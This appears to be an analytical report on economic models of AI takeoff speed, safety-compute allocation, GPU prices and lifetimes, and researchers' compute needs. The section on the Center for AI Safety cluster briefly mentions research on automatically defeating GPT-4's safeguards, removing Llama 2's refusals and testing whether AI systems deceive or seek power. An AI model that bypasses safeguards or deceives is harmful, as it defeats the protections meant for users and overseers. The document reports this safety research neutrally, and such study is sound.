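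Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three companies during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months if a common rule sets their research speeds for their joint benefit. The 18-month figure is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition to reproduce it, so only the 69-month figure is a result.

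In Gan's model, the assumed risk of catastrophe at the racing speed is 75 percent. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety would lower it to 53.6 percent, while the common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 percent. Safety spending is therefore only a partial substitute for slowing down. Slowing down helps more because safety knowledge grows every month, and a longer takeoff gives it far more time to accumulate. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, though its audits could reduce risk.

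### Safety compute during an 18-month takeoff

Gan's paper on the allocation of compute examines one company over the same 18 months. The company initially allocates 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months. The danger at any moment comes partly from having a powerful model in use and partly from training a more powerful one. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both by a factor of e^S.

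When safety research gets 5 percent of compute, each month of it adds 0.086 to S, so a year of it cuts all later danger by about 64 percent. Half of this learning comes from watching the company's deployed models and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety, so raising that share from 5 to 14.8 percent triples safety compute but makes learning only about 36 percent faster.

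Gan takes the main risk figures from the AI Futures Project, which estimates a 75 percent probability of losing control of AI if development proceeds at full speed and 40 percent under a strict safety regime. Gan represents that regime as a 12-month pause at the start. Three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale, which development covers in the last three months. Because 75 percent is at the high end of expert opinion, Gan repeats the calculation with 25 percent.

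The extra safety compute comes from customers, who give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff. The last two rows of the table apply Gan's equations to show how the risk changes if the 14.8 percent share starts late.

| Safety's share of compute | Risk, if 75% at full speed | Risk, if 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% | 25.0% |
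| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% |
| 14.8%, starting 6 months late | about 64% | about 19% |
| 14.8%, starting 12 months late | about 71% | about 22% |

Using compute for safety early works better because nearly all the danger comes after the first year, so the knowledge gained in that year protects against it. Diverting compute from customers also harms them less while the models are weaker. The plan that gives safety 25.8 percent of compute for the first year uses about 5 percent less safety compute over the full 18 months than the constant share, because total compute grows eightfold in that time. It still lowers the risk by another 5.5 percentage points.

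A six-month delay loses almost 40 percent of the benefit of the constant share, and a 12-month delay loses about three quarters. These figures slightly overstate the loss, because a late start also takes less from customers, and the company could use what it saved to provide a larger share afterwards.

Spending later could be better than spending early if safety research became much more productive as AI improved, but in Gan's scenario its productivity would have to more than triple over the takeoff. Gan also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of all compute, not on the number of chips. If more chips meant faster learning even at the same share, the case for spending early would be weaker, though most of the danger would still come at the end.

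### Committing before anyone knows how safety research works

One reason to wait is that nobody knows which safety methods work or how much compute they need. Gan tests how much this ignorance matters by having a regulator fix the shares for the whole takeoff without knowing which of 13 assumed versions of safety research is true. In some versions, the research is a quarter or half as productive as in the baseline, or more productive. In others, the research becomes more productive over time, its findings partly stop applying to stronger models, its progress depends on the amount of compute instead of the share, or the danger continues after the takeoff. Three versions combine several of these changes.

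Gan calculates the regret of each possible rule in each of the 13 versions, which is how much higher the risk of catastrophe is than if the regulator had known which version was true and chosen accordingly. The regulator picks the rule whose largest regret across the 13 versions is smallest. At the baseline budget, if customers can use all the compute that becomes free after the takeoff, that rule puts 14.5 percent of compute into safety and leaves capability research at 50 percent.

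In ten of the 13 versions, regret never exceeds 0.28 percentage points at any budget tested. In these versions the regulator knows in advance which rules fit its budget, and the best of those rules is nearly the same whichever version is true. When Gan varied other assumptions, such as the length of the takeoff, regret rose to at most 1.13 points.

This regret is what the regulator would gain by learning the truth about safety research immediately and for free, so information gained by waiting can't be worth more. In the baseline version, waiting six months loses nearly 7 points. For this kind of uncertainty and this kind of rule, the option value of waiting is therefore very small compared with the loss from delay.

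A commitment can have low regret and still do little good. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the risk at full speed is 97.9 percent, and the fixed rule lowers it to 96.8 percent. The regulator has no regret because no alternative within its budget would have done better. Gan's regulator has no other use for that budget, but a government could spend the money on saving lives elsewhere, so it would want to know first whether safety research was this unproductive.

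The other three versions include capability spillover, in which safety work also advances AI capability as a side effect. Gan assumes that a unit of safety compute advances capability by as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The largest regret is then 5.9 points, in a version where safety research also depends on the amount of compute. Regret can exceed 8 points at larger budgets.

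When safety research also improves the models, customers get better services sooner, so they lose less from the safety budget than the regulator expected. A regulator who had known this would have used the difference for more safety research. These points measure the regret, which is the risk that the extra research would have removed, not harm done by the spillover. The regret is a reason to learn about spillover early and to commit in stages, which keeps the ability to expand.

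Gan's test leaves out such stages. The regulator knows either nothing or everything, and it cannot change the shares as evidence arrives under either the fixed rule or the informed one. The probabilities are judgements about one scenario. The compute also belongs to a company that can study its own models freely, while outside researchers often have limited access and may learn less from each GPU-hour.

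Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Raising safety's share of that spending from 5 to 14.8 percent would take about $540 million a quarter at this one company. A public programme is unlikely to match that increase, but its researchers can publish findings that every company can use.

### Why a government is not in the race but has its deadline

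A government that funds independent safety research loses no prize if another country funds the same research first, and both countries benefit if the results are published. Tan's threshold therefore does not apply to its funding decision. The government more closely resembles the single investor in the previous section, and it can have good reasons to wait. But how much it loses by waiting depends on the companies' race, because findings that arrive after a deployment cannot make that deployment safer.

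Suppose a public machine takes two years to build and the government orders it the day the takeoff begins. In Gan's race, the machine arrives six months after the takeoff ends. Under the common rule on speed, researchers would have it for the last 45 months of a 69-month takeoff. An agreement to slow down would therefore make a slow construction project more useful, as well as making it safer to wait. Without such an agreement, a government has to order the machine well before the takeoff or rely on capacity it can rent or reassign within weeks.

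A fixed purchase of computing power also shrinks relative to what it is meant to study. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a public cluster that starts at one tenth its size will be about one eightieth its size 18 months later. If learning depends on that share, as Gan assumes, a cluster of a given size is most useful at the beginning. A government that waits can buy more chips for the same money, but it has to catch up with a larger total.

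In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider how a regulator should act when people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and as time passes. Scaling up risks making a dangerous technology irreversible, and waiting delays its benefits. They show that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as it learns. Among the rules with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator will not later want to abandon. The result concerns the risky technology, so it is not an argument for expanding safety compute slowly. If a government did impose such a limit, public research could help it learn more in the extra time.

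A state that funds safety research may also want its own companies or military to lead in AI, in which case it resembles the players in Tan's game. A general-purpose GPU cluster that it bought for safety research could serve capability research just as well. This flexibility protects the government against stranded capacity, but it also makes the promise to use the compute for safety less credible. Setting rules on who may use the cluster before it opens would make the promise more credible but remove some of that flexibility.

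### Whether public safety compute could speed up the race

Safety research can help AI companies build more capable models. The size of this spillover is uncertain, but Gan's equations suggest that the extra compute alone would not speed up AI progress much. Assuming that safety compute advances capability one fifth as much as capability research does, raising safety's share of compute to 14.5 percent ends the 18-month takeoff about six days early. Even if safety compute advanced capability just as much, the takeoff would end less than a month early. The rule that lowers the risk from 75 to 58.1 percent without spillover lowers it to 58.7 percent with a spillover of one fifth.

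This calculation has a weakness, because it counts compute but not ideas. One safety finding might improve models far more than a capability team could have with the same chips. Publishing the finding would at least give no company a lead. Gan finds that if every company published all its capability findings at once, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. Published safety research has a little of this effect, but it cannot remove the companies' private advantages, and foreign competitors can read it too.

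Companies might also do less safety research of their own if the public pays for it. In the extreme case, a company would move its entire 5 percent safety share into capability research. Gan's formulas imply that the takeoff would end about two weeks sooner and that the company's own safety learning would fall by half. The lost learning matters far more than the two weeks. A government can reduce this danger by funding work that companies have little reason to do themselves, such as checking their safety claims.

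Successful safety research could bring deployment forward. In the example from Tan's game, raising the probability of safe AGI from 80 to 90 percent lowers the competitive threshold from 12.5 to 11.1, because the prize is more likely to materialise. The expected loss from catastrophe also halves in this example, so the earlier deployment is still the better outcome. The result would be worse if research made developers more confident without making AI safer, for instance if a company presented a narrow test as proof that its model was harmless. Testers can make this less likely by stating in their results what they did not examine.

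None of these effects is a strong reason to withhold compute from independent researchers, but they do affect which projects deserve it. Evaluating a finished model probably advances capability less than research on better training methods, so a government worried about speeding up the race could fund evaluation first and add training research after seeing what the early projects produce.

### How much safety spending could be worth

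The race models do not compare safety with other uses of public money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does this with the values that American agencies place on human lives. People give up some consumption each year to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of a period, ten years in the baseline. The first dollar is worth spending if, approximately,

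e · T · W > 1

Here T is the number of years and e is the fraction of the avoidable risk that spending one year's entire GDP would remove. W is what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP.

Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction, half of which spending could eliminate. At $10 million a life, and allowing for ageing and discounting, the life of an average American ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption. Multiplying this by the avoidable risk of 0.5 percent gives a W of 0.6. If spending one year's GDP would remove half the avoidable risk, the left side of the formula is 3, so the first dollar spent brings about three dollars of benefit. This exceeds the threshold of 2 for an investor with a 4 percent cost of delay and 20 percent volatility, and is well above the thresholds of about 1.1 to 1.2 for one with a 40 percent cost of delay.

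Returns fall as spending grows, and in the baseline the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. These figures exclude the welfare of future generations. In the United States, 1 percent of GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, more than 2,000 times the combined public and private funding for the National AI Research Resource pilot.

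In 33 percent of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the first dollar would bring only 60 cents of benefit. Jones assumes the effectiveness of spending instead of measuring it, and the figure covers every kind of safety measure. More GPUs could be worth much less than the average if researchers mainly lack staff or access to models, or much more if a little compute would let existing staff do work they now have to give up.

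In Jones's model, the best yearly spending is higher when the risk is nearer, at 16.9 percent of GDP if it is five years away and 10.2 percent if it is 20 years away. Total spending is still lower in the five-year case, about 0.85 years of GDP compared with about two, because there are fewer years in which to spend. The model leaves out the option of waiting for better information, so it supports spending at a faster rate when time is short but doesn't settle when to start.

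Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would raise more money as companies bought more chips, so unlike a one-time cluster purchase, it could let public safety spending keep growing alongside company spending on chips.

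## What hardware prices and lifetimes show about waiting

The earlier examples assumed that hardware gets 20 or 30 percent cheaper each year. From 2023 to 2025, the cost of computation fell at least that fast on average for buyers of AI chips. Rental prices also fell until October 2025, when a shortage began to push them back up.

### What buyers gain by waiting

Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, the same computation costs a third less after one year and less than half as much after two. This makes g in the earlier threshold formula about 40 percent instead of the assumed 30. If the research loses value at 10 percent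 a year, the threshold for buying now rises from about 2.5 to about 3.2 times the cost.

The price of a given chip falls slowly. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7 percent a year. Most of the improvement in performance per dollar comes from new generations of chips, so it arrives in jumps. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. A government that waited through the first period would have saved almost nothing. Chips sold in 2025 gave 91 percent more performance per dollar than those sold in 2024, so waiting that year would have cut the cost of computation nearly in half. Waiting a few months for a chip that has already been announced can therefore save more than waiting a year between launches.

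A public buyer would probably gain less from waiting than the trend suggests. Epoch AI uses the performance listed on each chip's specification sheet, but memory and the connections between chips limit much real work. It also counts Google's and Amazon's chips at the price those companies pay their manufacturers, which is not available to outside buyers.

The data also stop at the end of 2025, just before servers became more expensive. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), contract prices for two common types of memory were on track in the first quarter of 2026 to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still shows growth of 49 percent a year, but nobody has yet measured how much of the trend continued in 2026.

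### What renters have lost by waiting

An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). By October 2025, one-year contracts cost $1.70 an hour. SemiAnalysis found that the contract price then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, although most observers had expected further falls as Blackwell chips reached the market. A government with $10 million to spend could have rented 5.9 million GPU-hours in October but only 4.3 million in March, so waiting five months would have left it with over a quarter less compute.

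SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents, open-weight models, and image and video generation. High server prices added to the shortage by leading some cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters.

Advertised prices did not show much of this. In the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, an index that combines many kinds of rental price stayed close to $2.80 for the H100 from October 2025 to March 2026, while contract prices climbed. Providers seldom change the price of on-demand capacity, which customers rent without a long contract, so it sold out instead of becoming more expensive. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s in March 2026, half had none left. Customers had also booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September.

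This weakens the case for holding the money back and renting quickly when a danger appears. The same advances in AI that make safety research urgent can attract paying customers, who then fill the available machines. A government could protect itself by signing a contract in advance or reserving the right to take over part of a machine it already funds.

Prices had not eased much by the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals in mid-October at $2.74 an hour, 4.6 percent more than a month earlier, and the median advertised price at $3.53. Rents for newer chips seem to have risen further. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) reports that the median on-demand price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that increase reflects a different mix of chips,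 since Blackwell had barely reached the market in 2024. The price of chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60.

Measures of the rental price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, differ widely. The investor Tunguz cites an index that rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks of spring 2026. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price at $9.52, without naming the index. An official who wants to know what a large B200 cluster would cost should ask providers for quotes.

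### Whether rents will fall again

*The Shape of Compute Curve* (2026), from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, discusses a remark by John Arnold, a former energy trader on Meta's board, that compute is "backwardated". This means that buyers pay more for immediate delivery than for later delivery, usually because they expect supply to catch up. Renters could then save money by waiting. The newsletter argues that this is worthwhile only if the returns to compute don't depend on when it is used, and that a company in a race could lose far more by waiting than it saved. The same comparison between savings and losses from delay applies to safety research with a deadline.

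The newsletter also doubts that anyone can forecast demand three to five years ahead, arguing that older chips would rent for much less without the coding agents that became popular in 2026. A futures market would at least show what traders expect. The exchange operator CME Group hoped to launch futures on GPU rents in early October 2026, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that the US regulator would not approve them in time.

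Past prices show how high rents must be for waiting to buy to be a mistake. Zeoli considers an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, and used 70 percent of the time. At the rents charged then, its work in the first two years was worth about $50,000 after running costs. By 2025, a dollar bought about 2.35 times as much performance as in 2023. If servers and networks had become cheaper as fast as chips, a buyer who waited two years would have paid about $17,000 for the same computing power. That buyer would have saved $23,000 but missed out on about $50,000 worth of work.

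This result depends on the 2023 shortage. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70, two years of the same use would have been worth only about $16,000, and waiting would have been the better choice. Buying early and waiting come out equal at a rent of roughly $2.30, although this slightly overstates the case for buying early, because the early buyer's chip will also need replacing sooner. H100 rents in 2026 were near or above that level. A government that would otherwise rent therefore gains little or nothing by postponing a purchase, unless the next generation of chips brings another large jump.

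### How long the equipment lasts

GPUs usually keep working until their owners decide to retire them. Zeoli finds that large cloud companies have kept chips in service for seven to nine years. On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, staff had to replace only six of 1,056 GPUs. The annual replacement rate was 0.36 percent for the older A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s. The H100 rate is based on about two replacements in five months, so it is weak evidence of how often those chips will need replacing in their fifth year.

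Their earning power declines much sooner. Amazon's cloud service charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020. Six years later, customers paid between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18 percent a year. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), warns that a chip loses nearly all its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output. Zeoli puts the cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, so it hasn't reached that point. If its rent kept falling at 18 percent a year, it would get there in another five to seven years. A glut of newer chips or expensive electricity could bring the date forward.

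Customers still want old chips. Zeoli reports that in August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the prices they had agreed to two or three years earlier. The Princeton article appeared in December 2025, before most of the rise in rents, and its argument would become stronger again if demand weakened.

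Companies have to estimate these lifetimes because their accounts spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the periods in their latest annual reports. Alphabet and CoreWeave generally use six years, Amazon five or six, Meta five to five and a half, and Microsoft two to six. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its equipment from six years to five because AI was advancing so quickly, which lowered its profit that year by $1.0 billion. On the same day Meta moved most of its servers to five and a half years, and its profit rose by $2.59 billion.

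The investor Michael Burry believes these periods are too long and estimates that the largest companies will understate their costs by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responds that better software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that a chip can still work even if it was a bad investment, so evidence of long service doesn't settle the dispute.

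Rajgopal also separates a chip's value in use, which is what it contributes to its owner's work, from its exit value, which is what a buyer would pay for it. A public programme should care most about value in use. Researchers who train small models can do valuable work on chips that no AI company wants. Exit value matters if the government changes its mind, but it is hard to estimate because few people trade used AI chips and prices swing with shortages. An unusual machine with built-in liquid cooling would probably be harder to sell than ordinary servers.

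Selling computing time may be easier than selling chips. According to MBI Deep Dives, Elon Musk's company xAI sold some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google when it could not use all of it. A government could also sell idle time if its security and procurement rules allow it.

Other parts of a data centre age at different speeds:

- Network equipment ages about as fast as chips. Meta gives most of its servers and network equipment the same accounting life, and some of Nvidia's newest systems join dozens of chips so closely that an owner has to replace chips and connections together.
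- Buildings and grid connections can serve several generations of chips. Rajgopal cautions, though, that newer chips may need more power and different cooling than an old building can provide.
- Staff who have learned to run one large machine can run the next, provided that the government doesn't leave them without work between the two.

### Sites take longer than chips

In March 2026, during the shortage, SemiAnalysis reported that new Blackwell clusters would not be ready until June or July, a wait of three or four months for a cloud company that already had a place to put them. Building a site takes much longer. Epoch AI estimates that even the fastest builders need about two years for a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws far more power than any public research machine. MBI Deep Dives warns that power, land, grid connections and large chip orders can each take several years to secure,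 and that a buyer who waits joins the queue later.

The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives three to five years as the usual time from funding to operation for a machine of this size. The university finished Isambard-AI in under two. It housed the computer in prefabricated modules instead of a conventional building, and it started with a small first phase. The government confirmed the money in late 2023, early users were running pilot projects on the first phase about a year later, and the full machine opened to researchers in August 2025.

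A government can save a lot of money by buying the chips last. If a site takes two years to prepare and the purchase trend continues, chips bought at the end give 2.2 times as much performance for the same money as chips bought at the beginning. The government also avoids paying for chips that sit in storage. The main risk is another shortage just when the site is ready. A government could reduce that risk by agreeing delivery dates with a supplier before choosing a chip model.

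A small first phase like Isambard-AI's would let researchers begin in the meantime, while most of the money for chips remained unspent.

### Falling in the rankings

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard mathematical problem. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the British supercomputer Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th place, and Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge, fell from 92nd to 117th (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*).

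Neither machine became slower. They fell in the ranking because faster computers joined the list, and Dawn fell further because more of the new computers were faster than it was. A machine with a lower rank is still useful if researchers want to use it, and demand for these two seems strong. Salmon cites an official evaluation which found that the two machines had enough capacity for their users in the period it studied, but that demand already seemed close to the limit.

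A machine's usefulness for safety research depends more on which models it can run than on its rank. Isambard-AI groups its chips in fours, and each group has about 864 gigabytes of memory. A model with 550 billion parameters, like the largest one in the training experiments described at the start, fills about 1,100 gigabytes if each parameter takes two bytes, so it needs at least two groups. Isambard-AI has 1,362 groups and could still run such a model if its rank fell to 100th.

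The decline is steeper relative to the AI companies than the ranking suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips of the H100's generation, which gives it roughly 0.4 percent as much computing power. The gap is widening, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

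### The cost of an hour

Isambard-AI also shows how important it is to keep a machine busy. Its cost is usually given as £225 million, or about £41,000 for each of its 5,448 chips. The true figure is unlikely to be much higher, because the £250 million the government put into the first stage of the programme covered both Isambard-AI and Dawn.

Five years contain 43,800 hours. If researchers use the chips 80 percent of the time, the purchase cost is about £1.20 per GPU-hour used. At 40 percent use, it is about £2.40. Electricity and staff are extra. The last column below assumes they cost 30p per chip for every hour of the five years, whether or not the chip is in use. None of the figures includes interest or resale value.

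| Share of hours in use | Purchase cost per GPU-hour used | With running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | £1.18 | £1.55 |
| 60% | £1.57 | £2.07 |
| 40% | £2.36 | £3.11 |

The October 2026 price for completed H100 rentals was about £2.11, at an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. Isambard-AI uses the GH200, which combines a GPU of the same generation with a general-purpose processor. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* showed GH200s from $2.29, or about £1.76, but that was the lowest listing, and a provider might not have thousands of chips at that price. Owning is clearly cheaper than renting at £2.11 with 80 percent use, about equal at 60 percent and much more expensive at 40 percent.

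Low use raises the cost of each GPU-hour just as a short life does. A machine that researchers use 40 percent of the time for five years delivers as many GPU-hours as one they use 80 percent of the time and scrap after two and a half. Sceptics in the depreciation dispute expect AI chips to last only about three years, which would put the purchase cost at £1.96 an hour at 80 percent use. If a government attracts too few users and the same machine is busy only 40 percent of the time, each hour of use would cost more than that, even if the chips lasted five years.

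Buying and running the hardware in this example costs about £297 million over five years. At 80 percent use and a constant rent of £2.11, renting the same hours would cost about £402 million, or about £105 million more than owning. If the rent instead fell by 18 percent a year, as the A100's did, renting would cost about £281 million, slightly less than owning. At 40 percent use, renting is cheaper whether or not the rent falls.

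An owner can recover some of the cost of idle chips by leasing them out. In the 40 percent case with constant rents, owning costs about £95 million more than renting. The government could recover that difference by leasing out another 40 percent of the hours at £1 an hour, less than half the market price.

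## Whether lack of compute is what holds independent safety research back

A public machine stays busy only if researchers want more compute than they have and can use it. The main surveys on this cover AI researchers in general, so they are indirect evidence about the much smaller group doing independent safety work.

### What researchers report

In 2022 CSET asked AI researchers in the United States what limited their work. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses, mostly from academics. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, and 52 percent rated large amounts of compute that highly. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents had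 also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

The survey may understate the problem, because people with little compute tend to choose topics that need little. One respondent wanted more compute but chose projects that could do without it. Such a researcher rarely abandons a project for lack of compute, even if the shortage has shaped their work. CSET also ran the survey months before ChatGPT appeared, when fewer researchers worked with large language models. Respondents who already used a lot of compute worried most about running short, and the academics among them worried more than any other group.

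Self-selection makes the results harder to interpret. CSET had contact details for about 31,000 people, and fewer than 2 percent of them responded. People who feel short of compute may have been more likely to answer a survey about it, which would make the shortage look worse than it is. But the heaviest users may have been too busy to respond.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a smaller survey, found much more dissatisfaction. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Of the 50 academics who answered, 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing, and 66 percent rated their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. For 41 percent, the cluster could not run one job across several machines, which makes it hard to work with models of more than about 7 billion parameters. But the researchers recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter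 and in academic chat groups, which probably attracted people with complaints. About 60 percent of the respondents were PhD students, who seldom control a budget.

Researchers have uneven access to hardware, which averages hide. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) covers people who work on language technology in companies and universities. Of the 229 who reported how many GPUs they could use, 62 percent had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had access to 86 percent of all the GPUs in the sample.

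These results are compatible if most researchers do work that needs little compute and a minority are badly short of it. In that case, a government would gain little by giving every safety researcher a few more GPUs and would do better to find the projects held up by a lack of compute.

Buying compute does not ensure that it reaches those projects. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) reports that participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop described large jobs that wait in the queue on shared campus machines and never run. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that researchers at the universities with the most research activity made up 71 percent of users of American national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three quarters of the computing time. *After the Award* (2026), a study of ten programmes that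 offer academics advanced models or compute, warns that official counts can include credits that nobody managed to activate and accounts that researchers could not use with their data. Shortages are also far worse in some places than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a United Nations figure that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources.

### How much compute safety studies use

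Most published AI research uses little computing power. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used thousands. Papers on security, the category closest to safety testing, had a lower median than the rest, although the difference was not statistically significant.

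These numbers are probably too low. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs the project had used. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 lead authors, recruited through university mailing lists and social media. For 140 papers, they could compare the published GPU count with the author's own account, and in 46 percent of cases the author reported using more. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments left out of the final paper.

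Even so, the typical project is affordable. The median project in the survey lasted 123 days, and renting four A100s nonstop for that long would cost about $12,000 to $19,000 at 2026 prices.

Among safety studies that report their compute or its cost, compute costs range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. AI agents did the research in two of the studies in the table, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues).

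| Study | What it ran | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety penalty for models that reason | 120 GPU-hours of training | $300 |
| Chen and colleagues, ten alignment failures | 830 GPU-hours of training, plus AI agents | $12,000 |
| Wen and colleagues, weak models supervising strong ones | 800 hours of work by AI agents, plus training | $18,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine tests, once | $40,000 |
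| The same comparison, repeated for credible statistics | Nine models on nine tests, eight times | $320,000 |

The $12,000 is a calculation from the study's settings. It assumes that every agent ran for the full 48 hours allowed and that the GPUs cost as much as H100s, and it excludes the cost of scoring the models. Every item in the table except the last costs less than a researcher's annual salary, which supports the respondents who told CSET they would rather hire people.

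But the table includes only studies that somebody managed to run. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take academics to train existing models from scratch. On four A100s, a model with 1 billion parameters took 18 days and one with 6.9 billion took 170 days. A safety researcher would need to train at least two 7-billion-parameter models to test whether different training data would produce a safer one, and cannot do that with four GPUs for a few days.

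The larger model takes 77 days on eight A100s, or about 15,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $15,000 to $23,000 to rent. Someone with no cloud budget could not afford that, but a modest voucher would cover it. Still, researchers seem to prefer money to compute. When CSET asked what they would like from the government, 325 chose grants and 268 chose compute.

It is also unclear how much additional chips improve research. Hao and colleagues found that the number of GPUs a project used was only modestly related to how often it was cited. At the one conference that publishes its rejected papers, accepted and rejected papers used very similar amounts of compute. Neither comparison includes studies that researchers never attempted, and citations are a poor measure of whether a paper made any AI system safer.

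The case for a large public machine rests on projects that need as much compute as those near the bottom of the table, or more, such as repeated tests of AI agents on long tasks or training experiments at several model sizes. Few independent researchers can pay for this work, and four more GPUs would not help them.

### One free cluster for safety researchers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, has run a small version of what a government might build. It set up a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gave safety researchers free access to it and a team to help them.

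The work it supported includes an automatic method for getting past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models, and a test of whether AI systems deceive or seek power in text-based environments. A broad assessment of how far people can trust GPT models won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In another project, researchers spent only a few hundred dollars to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with almost every harmful request. CAIS lists these as research that the cluster supported, but the researchers may have been able to do it elsewhere, and those on the Llama 2 project clearly could have because they needed so little money.

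Access has been restricted. At one time the CAIS application form was closed, and a note said the limited capacity was mainly for professors. At another, CAIS accepted new outside users only if they had a safety research grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Demand evidently exceeded supply, though that is common when something is free. A small fee, paid from researchers' grants, would have revealed more about how much they valued the compute hours.

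The cluster is large enough for most academic safety work. An open-weight model with 550 billion parameters needs at least 14 of the chips just to fit in memory, so several teams could each run one at the same time. A single team using the whole cluster could train a 6.9-billion-parameter model in a few days.

The cluster is far too small to develop a leading model from scratch. Running all 256 chips for a year would provide about 2.2 million GPU-hours, worth $2.3 million to $3.5 million at 2026 rents. Developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers also could not use the cluster to settle whether a safety method that works on small models still works when a company trains its largest one. They would struggle to do so even with a national machine twenty times the size, so those who need the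 answer have to work with a company.

### Relying on a company's promise

Companies have offered to meet part of the need. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left in May 2024 and said that the company had not kept the promise. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, later reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources for safety measures.

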